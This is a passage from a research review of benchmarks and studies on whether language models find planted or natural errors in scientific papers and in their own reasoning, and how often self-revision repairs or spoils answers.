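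Nguyen and colleagues used 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and pure mathematics. They ran the two most expensive models on only 24 of the papers, and their main results come from that subset. The table gives the share of errors that GPT-5.5 found.

| Type of error | Examples | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Changed sign, subscript or number | 45.8% | 47.3% |
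| Reasoning | Circular argument, missing case in a proof | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Claim | False theoretical or empirical statement | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Experimental | Reversed causality, misinterpreted result | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| All | | 59.8% | 71.6% |

Surface errors were the hardest to find, even though a reader can catch one within a single equation. A wrong subscript may be easy to overlook among thousands of symbols, while a false claim may conflict with several other sentences. Some of the missed errors may also have been invalid, because the doubtful items in the audit were concentrated among altered numbers and empirical claims. The running summary helped most with errors that require connecting different parts of a paper and hardly helped with those that need only one equation.

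In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors with extended reasoning and 66 without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42, and the commercial service Reviewer3 found 30. The systems that found more errors generally made more comments. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments across the ten papers, compared with 125 from Reviewer3. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 found 52 errors and made 227 comments, fewer of each than the older Opus 4.6, which found 59 and made 310. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so his results can't show whether Opus 4.8 is less sensitive to errors or has a higher threshold for reporting them. He also cautions that a gap of a few errors may be due to chance.

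The models often caught different errors. Together, the general-purpose models found 91, and adding the two commercial services raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different models. Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with OpenAIReview, where six models together caught 83.3% of errors and the best single model caught 71.6%. Combined reviews also include the mistaken comments from each model, and neither study measured this effect.

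The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions. One paper no longer contained its preregistration details or its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried several analyses and published the most favourable. No sentence in the altered paper is wrong, so the reviewer has to know what such a paper should contain and notice what is missing.

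### Judging a changed method

A model can find a suspicious passage without understanding its consequences. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) test whether models can judge how a change of method would affect an experiment. They reconstruct a proposal of about 1,000 words from a published machine-learning paper, then make a flawed version that typically differs in only 2% of its text. For instance, the flawed version may vary a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody could tell which caused the result. The model is given both versions and must pick the sounder one.

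This design largely removes the need to search for the error, because the difference between the versions shows where it is. It also reduces the problem of mistakes already in the source paper, because the original only has to be better than the altered version on the point that changed.

Ebadian and colleagues show each pair in both orders and count it as solved only if the model picks the original both times. Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs. Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. Fable 5, also from Anthropic, declined to answer 7.8% of them and solved 79.6% of the rest. The older Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of individual presentations but solved only 43% of pairs. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first.

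Models that chose the flawed version had often noticed the relevant problem and then excused it. One model acknowledged that the altered proposal leaked information from the labels but preferred it because it disclosed the leak. In other cases, models treated common practice in the field as evidence that a method was valid. On 896 harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one proposal contained a flaw, and better still when told the category of flaw. Results from tests in which models are told there is an error may therefore overstate how well they would do in a blind test.

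A reviewer usually sees only one version of a proposal. When models rated each version separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the original the higher average rating in 68.8% of pairs, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate this way than when it chose between the two versions side by side.

Some of the apparent failures were faults in the test. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, based on a review by people with graduate training in machine learning. A judge that solved every valid pair and guessed on the others would score about 90%. Reviewers accepted 93% of the sampled pairs that at least two of three strong models had solved, but only 66% of those that all three had failed. They often agreed that the altered method was different but considered it a legitimate alternative.

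### Human reviewers on the same kind of test

Medical journals tested human reviewers with planted errors long before anyone tested language models this way. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and none spotted more than five, according to the review *The Peer Review Process*. Hiding the authors' names did not improve detection. One group didn't know about the study and received the paper as an ordinary submission, but Godlee and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between any of the groups.

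Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, agreed to take part. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%. On the second paper, trained reviewers found about three major errors, while untrained reviewers found 2.13. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the advantage was no longer clear.

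These figures may understate what the reviewers could detect. Although the reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to list its other faults. Some reviewers looked up the original articles. A few of these reviewers assumed that a published study must be good, while others realised that someone had altered the paper and searched harder. Language models with web access could also find the originals, and Teo and colleagues acknowledge that a system built to exploit their test could compare the two versions.

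The best model in Litvak's test found more than twice the share of errors that the medical reviewers found in their trials. The comparison is loose, because the papers and errors were different and GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, far more than an editor would expect from a human reviewer. The trials still show that expert reviewers commonly miss most planted errors. FLAWS has no human score, so GPT-5's 39.1% isn't evidence that the model was worse than a human reviewer.

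### Traces of the alteration and missing controls

A planted error can stand out because the rest of the paper still describes the original study. In the example of shared training and test data, the experimental setup section still describes separate data. Researchers who had really made that mistake would probably have described the shared data consistently or not mentioned it.

The new wording can also look out of place. Human raters assessed 50 of Teo and colleagues' contradictions and found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences and 8% were obviously machine-written. The researchers' review system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, found over 70% of contradictions of a paper's main claims. It found 16% of genuine errors in withdrawn papers, or 26% when the grader also accepted similar objections. Telltale wording probably explains only part of this drop. The withdrawn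 papers came mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine-learning papers. The stated reasons for withdrawal were also sometimes vague. One paper's authors reported only a flaw in Lemma 9, and under the strict rule the system got no credit for questioning whether that lemma was correct.

Planted errors aren't always easier to find than genuine ones, though. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 29 genuine errors in equations or proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them, compared with 42% of the errors planted in Litvak's psychology papers. The subjects and types of error differ too much to show which kind is easier in general. Results can also be biased by how testers create and select planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors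 written by one language model may be especially noticeable to others, which would inflate scores. Xi and colleagues' filter removes errors that a model can find, which lowers scores.

Most of these studies include no control papers without planted errors, although some models report errors in almost any paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether published articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B reported them in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in over 90% of the articles from six of the journals. A brief manual check found that some of the reports were wrong, some identified real but minor errors, such as a missing decimal point, and some were plausible.

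An unaltered paper is an imperfect control, because an objection to it may be a false alarm or may identify a real error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and measured false positives on unaltered copies. Almost any paper of this length will attract some comments, so someone has to judge each objection separately. Nguyen and colleagues have only indirect evidence about false alarms, from a public version of OpenAIReview. Its users voted against 283 comments, and a model that sorted these by likely reason classed 109 as false positives. But users voted on only 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw, so we can't tell from the votes how often the system was wrong.

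## Tests with errors planted in the model's own answer

A tester can see how a model treats a known error in its own work by writing the start of the model's answer, including the error, and letting the model continue. This method, called prefilling, works because a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. In a chat, hidden markers separate the user's messages from the model's own turns. The model has no separate record of which words it produced, so it processes a planted sentence in its own turn just as it would process one it had written. Most commercial models don't allow prefilling, so the research mainly uses open models.

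### The same error in two places

Tsui's Self-Correction Bench uses prefilling to compare two placements of the same error. In Tsui's example, the model stops without correcting the false sum 1 + 1 = 3 when it is in the model's own turn, but replies that the sum is 2 when the error is in the user's message.

The benchmark has three sets of items. The table gives the average share of correct final answers for 14 models that don't use extended reasoning.

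| Set | Items | Planted error | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | Wrong answer to a trivial question | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | Faulty step in a school mathematics solution | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Real mistake by another language model | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

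Tsui summarises the gap between the two placements as the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (share right with the error in the model's turn) ÷ (share right with the error in the user's message)

On GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B reaches the right answer 1.9% of the time when the error is in its own turn and 65.2% of the time when the error is in the user's message, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. A value of zero means the placement makes no difference, and a negative value means the model does better when the error is in its own turn. Tsui also sets the value to zero if a model never reaches the right answer with the error in the user's message. The average for the 14 models is 64.5%.

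The average blind spot of 64.5% is a relative drop in score, not the share of errors that the models leave uncorrected. A blind spot can be large even when a model corrects few errors in either place. Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 89% on PRM800K-SC because its score falls from 18.1% to 2.0%, a drop of 16 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that Tsui could test, has a smaller blind spot of 57% on the trivial questions, but its score falls by 57 points, from 99.7% to 42.7%. Scores also vary widely between models. With the error in its own turn, Llama 4 Scout answered 97.6% of the trivial questions correctly, while Qwen3-14B, with its extended reasoning switched off, answered 0.4% correctly.

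Tsui then added the word "Wait" right after the error in the model's turn, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" helped less. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed but did not use it without a prompt. However, Tsui knew that every item contained an error and where it was, so the placement of "Wait" also hinted at where to look. A system checking its own natural errors would not get that hint.

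The blind spot of reasoning models is near zero and sometimes negative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, got 91.6% of the GSM8K-SC items right with the error in its own turn and 88.9% with the error in the user's message. Some of these models generate the hint without being given it, and QwQ-32B began 77% of its continuations on PRM800K-SC with "Wait". The Qwen3 models, which can run with or without extended reasoning, have the blind spot only when extended reasoning is off.

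### Two proposed causes

Tsui attributes the blind spot first to training texts. Developers teach models to answer using examples, most of which are polished answers with no visible mistakes. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hold on", in public collections of such examples. The median example contained none in five collections of ordinary answers, compared with 30 and 170 in two large collections of answers from reasoning models. Reasoning models write much longer texts, so counts per example exaggerate the difference, but length is unlikely to explain all of it.

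To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces that included corrections. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the traces came from subjects other than mathematics. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy with the error in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy with the error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall also shrinks the blind spot, because the formula divides by the accuracy on errors in the user's message. If that accuracy had stayed at 65.2%, the remaining blind spot on this set would have been 44% instead of 35%.

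*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the habit of writing "wait" to announce a correction comes from training texts. The open model OLMo-3 used the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its first stage of training, and 4.03 times after a second stage whose data included reasoning traces. The paper also examines 18 models that did not use the word and were then trained directly with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Their accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of them still hardly ever wrote "wait".

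The second proposed cause is the way a model represents who is speaking. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at every layer. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error in both versions of each item and averaged the differences between them. The average difference is a direction in activation space that separates text in the model's turn from the same text in a user's message. Tsui then left the text unchanged, with the error still in the model's turn, and subtracted a multiple of this direction from the activations at that token in one layer. This pushed the model towards the state it would have been in if the user had written the error.

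This steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of right answers on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%, closing 38% of the gap between the two placements. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's share from 19.0% to 31.4%, closing 18% of the gap. Steering equally hard in a random direction had almost no effect on either model, so the particular direction matters. The same direction also helped on the other two sets, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where the gap was already small. Stronger steering sometimes lowered scores, and Llama's score on the trivial questions fell from 48.6% to 27.3%. Adding "Wait" hardly moves the activations along this direction, so it must improve correction in some other way.

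Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, also tested the effect of conversational role. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and told the model to audit its work. In other versions, they repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the model named and rejected the claim significantly more often in at least one of these versions. The largest increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim in the basic version, but did so 87% of the time when the claim also appeared in stored memory. The two reasoning models improved less, and only one of them did so significantly.

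Each of these rates comes from only 30 items. The basic version contained the claim once and the others contained it twice, so repetition may explain part of the increase. In a follow-up test on one model, Chen and colleagues found that setting the claim apart with brackets or tags that named no role accounted for some of the increase. The models often worked out the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim. A test that counts explicit corrections would score such a case as a failure, while Tsui's test, which is scored on the final answer, would count it as a success.

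### The same design with natural errors

Tsui also took wrong answers that three small models had given and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. These results can't usefully be compared with the model's own turn, because the model by definition left these errors uncorrected there, so the blind-spot formula would give 100% whatever the model did.

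Qwen2.5-7B recovered from 89.5% of the planted GSM8K-SC errors when they were in the user's message, but from only 6.4% of its own errors on ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics problems. Part of the difference arises because a model's own errors occur on the problems it finds hard, and ProcessBench includes olympiad problems. But when Tsui removed the two hardest sources of problems, the recovery rate was still only 12.5%.

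Tsui treats the range of 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of natural errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Some of the successes may have been second attempts that happened to be right, and the remaining errors may have been beyond the models' knowledge. Tsui therefore warns that the 64.5% figure reflects the controlled design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in real use. The studies in "Tests on errors the model really made" address that question more directly.

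### "Wait" after correct work

Every item in Self-Correction Bench contains an error, so the benchmark can't show whether "Wait" would also lead models to change correct answers. Kou and colleagues used error-free controls to study the related question of when a model writes "wait" on its own. They gave OLMo-3 the opening steps of correct solutions, along with copies containing one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

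| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Reinforcement learning made "wait" a better sign of an error, but it also made the model more likely to say it. If 5% of passages contained an error, only about 13% of the trained model's "waits" would follow one. The rest would be false alarms, which do little harm if the model rechecks the step and confirms it. Kou and colleagues did not measure how often the model instead changed something correct.

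*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes tests in which researchers repeatedly added "Wait" when models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had finished, to make them continue. In almost all the comparisons, accuracy was lower than when the models stopped by themselves. One model solved a problem correctly and reached the same answer after two forced restarts. After the third, it reopened parts it had already settled and ended with a wrong answer.

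Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found the opposite with similar models, but on problems in which they had planted errors. Adding "Wait" raised accuracy for all four models they tested. Both results can be true, because revision has more to repair and less to spoil when every problem starts with an error. None of these experiments added a single "Wait" to correct answers from the models in Tsui's main test, so it is still unknown how often Tsui's remedy spoils correct answers.

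### Training on planted errors

Tsui trained a model on corrections written by reasoning models and then tested it on planted errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) instead trained three small models to correct planted errors and tested whether the models could then correct natural ones. Their tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

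Every step was correct in 80% of the training solutions. In the rest, Wu and colleagues replaced one to four steps with errors. After each error they inserted the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but training skipped the error itself so that they wouldn't learn to make it.

The planted errors closely resembled natural ones. Wu and colleagues collected 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted candidates for each. At least one candidate matched the natural error exactly in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Even so, training on planted errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

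To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after an error and let the trained models continue. The natural errors in this test came from twin models that started from the same point but were trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 flagged all the planted multiplication errors and still flagged 78% of the natural ones. However, it corrected only 40% of the natural errors, compared with 99% of the planted ones.

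Models often admitted a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 did this in 25% of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error. Wu and colleagues also write that models that noticed an error without correcting it almost always repeated it, but their figures for Qwen2.5 don't support such a strong claim. Of all natural errors, the model failed to correct 60%. It noticed 38% without correcting them, but repeated only about 15% (25% of 60%).

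One possible explanation is that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. Wu and colleagues tested this with Sudoku, where finding a valid move requires a search but checking one only requires seeing whether it breaks a rule. Recognition of natural errors still collapsed. They conclude that the models learned to correct planted errors but not the errors that a particular calculation leads them to make. The same wrong number can be a random slip in one calculation and the model's most likely next step in another, and in the second case the model will tend to repeat it even after stating that something is wrong. Wu and colleagues did not score needless corrections, so the study doesn't show how often the models announced mistakes in correct steps.

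Training on a model's own answers may work better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models only to judge whether their own current answers were right, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It then tested recovery on 1,545 problems where GPT-4.1 had planted mistakes in the opening steps of a solution. The trained models recovered much more often than untrained ones, while training to solve problems helped only slightly. Practice on natural errors therefore helped with planted ones, although Wu and colleagues had found that practice on planted errors largely failed to help with natural ones. The tasks and training methods differ too much for a strict comparison, and the recovery test contained no natural errors.

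### Recovery from corrupted working

Reasoning models write out their working before they give a final answer, so a tester can plant an error in the working and see whether it reaches the answer. Phan and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, planting arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the working. On school mathematics problems, the R1-based models openly corrected the error in less than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, the working ended with a wrong result but the final answer was right. In one example, the working reached $20 and the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

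Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected its working in 42.7% of the school problems and 81.9% of a harder set, and recovered silently in another 20.1% and 10.8%. Phan and colleagues considered whether silent recovery occurred because the models had memorised the answers or had ignored the working and solved the problem afresh. Neither explanation can account for all of it, because the models also recovered silently on newly written problems and when given only the faulty working, without the question.

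Silent recovery was much rarer when the models made their own errors. Phan and colleagues report that wrong working was followed by a right answer on at most 1.9% of unaltered problems. That figure is out of all unaltered problems, including the many that the models solved without trouble. When the working ended wrong, the models recovered in up to 11% of cases. This is still far below the rate for planted errors, but Phan and colleagues planted errors in problems that the models could mostly solve, while natural errors that last to the end of the working tend to be on problems the models can't solve.

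Counting only the errors that remain at the end of the working also misses those the model fixes along the way. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps in 1,260 pieces of model reasoning depend on one another. Each piece contained an average of 19.1 checks of a recent step and 6.1 checks of a whole answer. Most of the reasoning models' wrong steps played no part in deriving the final answer. A planted error that the rest of the solution builds on therefore differs from many natural errors, which the model corrects or abandons within a few steps.

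The form of the planted text can also affect the result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on worked solutions that ended with an explicit answer. The models scored 95% and 98.7% when the steps were corrupt but the answer line was right, and 40% and 35.3% when only the answer line was wrong. If a tester corrupts the steps but leaves the right answer at the end, the model may simply copy that answer and appear to have recovered. The silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues found don't have this problem, because the working in those cases ended with a wrong result.

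Prefilling can also use a model's own failed work, which avoids artificial errors. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points, and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the paper's examples, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. Success from an early cut may not involve any correction, because the error may come after the cut. The later drop suggests that the model seldom recovers once it has gone wrong.

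Models can get better at recovering from errors by practicing on their own failures. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes training a model to continue from the openings of failed answers. Its developers tested recovery on 131 problems that every model in the comparison sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so each model was capable of reaching the right answer. They gave each model the first 10% to 90% of one of its own wrong answers to continue, and the models trained with this method recovered more often.

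## Tests on errors the model really made: finding and repairing them without the answer

Testing a model on its own errors avoids the question of whether planted errors resemble real ones. The tester collects the model's answers, has the model check or revise them, and uses the answer key only to score the result. Several early studies also used the key during revision, which made self-correction look much better than it was.

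### Early reports and the answer key

In 2023, researchers reported large gains from RCI and Reflexion, two methods for making a model criticise and revise its own answers. RCI raised scores by about 7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Both methods had used the right answers to guide revision. Later that year, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without those answers, using OpenAI's models of the time and up to two rounds of revision.

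| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key, one round | Revised without the key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

When a program uses the answer key to send back only wrong answers, a reviser can raise the score just by guessing among the options it has not yet tried. Suppose a model gets 760 of 1,000 five-option questions right, and the program sends back the other 240. On average, the reviser gets 60 of them right in the first round, when it has four options left, and 60 of the remaining 180 in the second, when it has three. The score rises from 76% to 88% without the reviser detecting any errors. GPT-3.5 started from almost the same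 score on CommonSenseQA and reached 89.7%, so guessing could account for nearly all of its gain.

Without the answer key, the same reviser would have to treat all 1,000 answers alike. If it replaced every one, it would lose all 760 right answers and correct only 60 wrong ones. GPT-3.5 did better than that, but its accuracy on CommonSenseQA still fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, so it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems leads it to switch to one of them.

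Guessing can't explain the gain on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 repaired about a third of its wrong answers there within two rounds, but on its own it could not identify which answers were wrong. Without the key, it kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often spoiled a right one than repaired a wrong one.

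Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised either model's score. The wording did affect how far Llama 2's score on GSM8K fell. After one round, it dropped from 62% to 43.5% with a request to report serious problems, and to 58% with a request to verify the answer and explain.

### What a fair comparison requires

Kamoi and colleagues argued in their 2024 survey that the literature had mixed up three questions. The first is whether a model can improve its best first answer using only what it already knows. The second is whether it can do so with outside information, such as search results or the output of a program. The third is whether self-correction gives better final answers than other uses of the same amount of computation. A study can answer one of these questions and leave the others open. For example, a study that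 lets a system search the web only while it checks its answer can address the second question, but not the first or third.

Comparing methods that use equal computing sets a high bar for self-correction, because a model can also use the extra computing to solve the problem several times and take a majority vote, a method called self-consistency. Huang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers. On GSM8K, one answer per problem scored 76.7%. A debate that used nine answers scored 83.0%, but a vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%, so the debate's gain over a single answer doesn't show that the criticism helped.

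A weak first prompt can also inflate the gain. Kamoi and colleagues found that Self-Refine, another early method, had used instructions or worked examples that did not match the task for the first answer, but suitable ones for the correction. They concluded that no major study up to May 2024 had shown models correcting themselves on general tasks under fair conditions when the only feedback came from prompting the same model. Models could usually revise well when they had reliable feedback, so the bottleneck was producing it.

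Kamoi and colleagues allowed for exceptions when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, anyone can check a proposed solution by working it out. They also said that negative results should come from strong correction prompts. Most of the studies they reviewed, including that of Huang and colleagues, used simple ones, so the early failures don't prove that every prompt would fail.

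### Finding an error and repairing it

Li measured detection and repair separately on natural errors. Three models each attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and made 346 errors in total. Li then gave each model each of its own wrong solutions and tested whether it called the solution incorrect, whether it could repair it, whether it could repair it after naming the faulty step, and whether it succeeded within three rounds of checking and solving again.

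| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Repaired | Repaired with its own location hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) | 6 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 114 (68%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) | 90 (61%) |

The models detected and repaired their errors at clearly different rates. Claude 3 Haiku repaired 43 solutions but called only 15 incorrect in the detection test, so it repaired at least 28 that it had accepted. GPT-3.5 flagged most of its errors but repaired about a quarter.

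Li puts more emphasis on the finding that the two weaker models repaired a larger share of their errors than DeepSeek-Chat, which solved 94% of the problems at the first attempt. Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading a problem, while weaker ones make more arithmetic slips. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat repaired 5 of 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for that share, 6% to 35%, overlaps with those of both other models. Each model also classified its own errors, some of which it may not have understood. The shares of DeepSeek-Chat's errors in each class are 44%, 33% and 22%, which don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so the labels probably cover only some of its errors. A simpler possible explanation is that the problems a strong model still gets wrong are the hardest in the set, and a few may have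 mistakes in the answer key that no revision could repair.

Li states in the abstract that location hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8 with hints. Hints cut the other two models' repairs by nearly half or more. The models generated the hints themselves, so many probably pointed to the wrong step.

The high scores over three rounds need particular caution because Li tested revision only on wrong solutions, and so did not measure how often it spoils right ones. A system without the answer key would also have to handle GPT-3.5's 332 right answers, and spoiling 45 of them, or 14%, would cancel out its 45 single-round repairs. DeepSeek-Chat had 470 right answers, so spoiling 1% of them would cancel out its five repairs. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are also old models, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones.

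### Repairs weighed against damage

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, as part of a larger benchmark called CorrectBench. Using CoVe, a method in which a model writes questions to verify its own answer and then revises it, Claude repaired 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones. These rates cover all wrong and all right answers, so each depends on both flagging and revising. Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction can repair errors effectively with little harm.

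Whether it raises the score depends on how good the first answers were. The table below applies the rates that Tie and colleagues measured on each test to the model's first-answer scores, assuming the same rates hold for all its answers.

| Test | Right first answers per 1,000 | Repaired with CoVe | Spoiled with CoVe | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 323 | 214 | 26 | +188 |
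| AQUA (mathematics) | 813 | 67 | 65 | +2 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 883 | 61 | 59 | +2 |

On two of the three tests, the check repaired at least a third of the errors but would leave the score almost unchanged. RARR, which searches the web while revising, did better, repairing 47.1% of wrong answers and spoiling 4.5% of right ones. But the model wrote its first answers without the search results, so this is the asymmetric comparison that Kamoi and colleagues warned about.

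The large gain on GPQA may also be partly due to poor first answers. The models in CorrectBench averaged 18.6% on GPQA before correction. Researchers usually present GPQA with four options, so random guessing would score 25%. If Tie and colleagues kept the options, the models did worse than chance on the first prompt, and almost any second prompt could have helped. The results also varied greatly between methods. Reflexion without outside tools lowered the average GSM8K score by 18.8 points, while Self-Refine raised it by 5.3. Correction made little difference for DeepSeek-V3, whose first answers were already among the best.

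On 150 competition mathematics problems, CoVe raised accuracy from 68.5% to 75.0% but also used about two and a half times as much text. Tie and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a majority vote using a similar amount of text.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models and asked which tasks benefit from self-correction. One task, SAT, was to assign "true" or "false" to the variables in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. The study also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from which it took only multiple-choice ones.

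Stav and colleagues report repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all items. The next table instead shows repaired answers as a share of those that were wrong at first, and spoiled answers as a share of those that were right at first. The Gemini Pro row is for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the first two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

| Model | SAT: wrong repaired | SAT: right spoiled | BBEH, open-ended: wrong repaired | BBEH, open-ended: right spoiled | HLE: wrong repaired | HLE: right spoiled |
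|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 15% | 24% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 14% | 24% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 22% | 7% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 24% | 25% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 9% | 0.5% | 16% | 27% |

Revision raised every model's score on all three tasks, but for different reasons. On SAT, the models repaired at least half of their errors and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, as one would expect from a working check. On HLE, most of them changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, but their scores still rose because they had so few right answers to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 began with 11% right, and after revision it was right on 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and on 12% of the others. That is closer to answering again from scratch than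 to correcting errors. At the same rates, a model that began with 80% right would lose most of its score.

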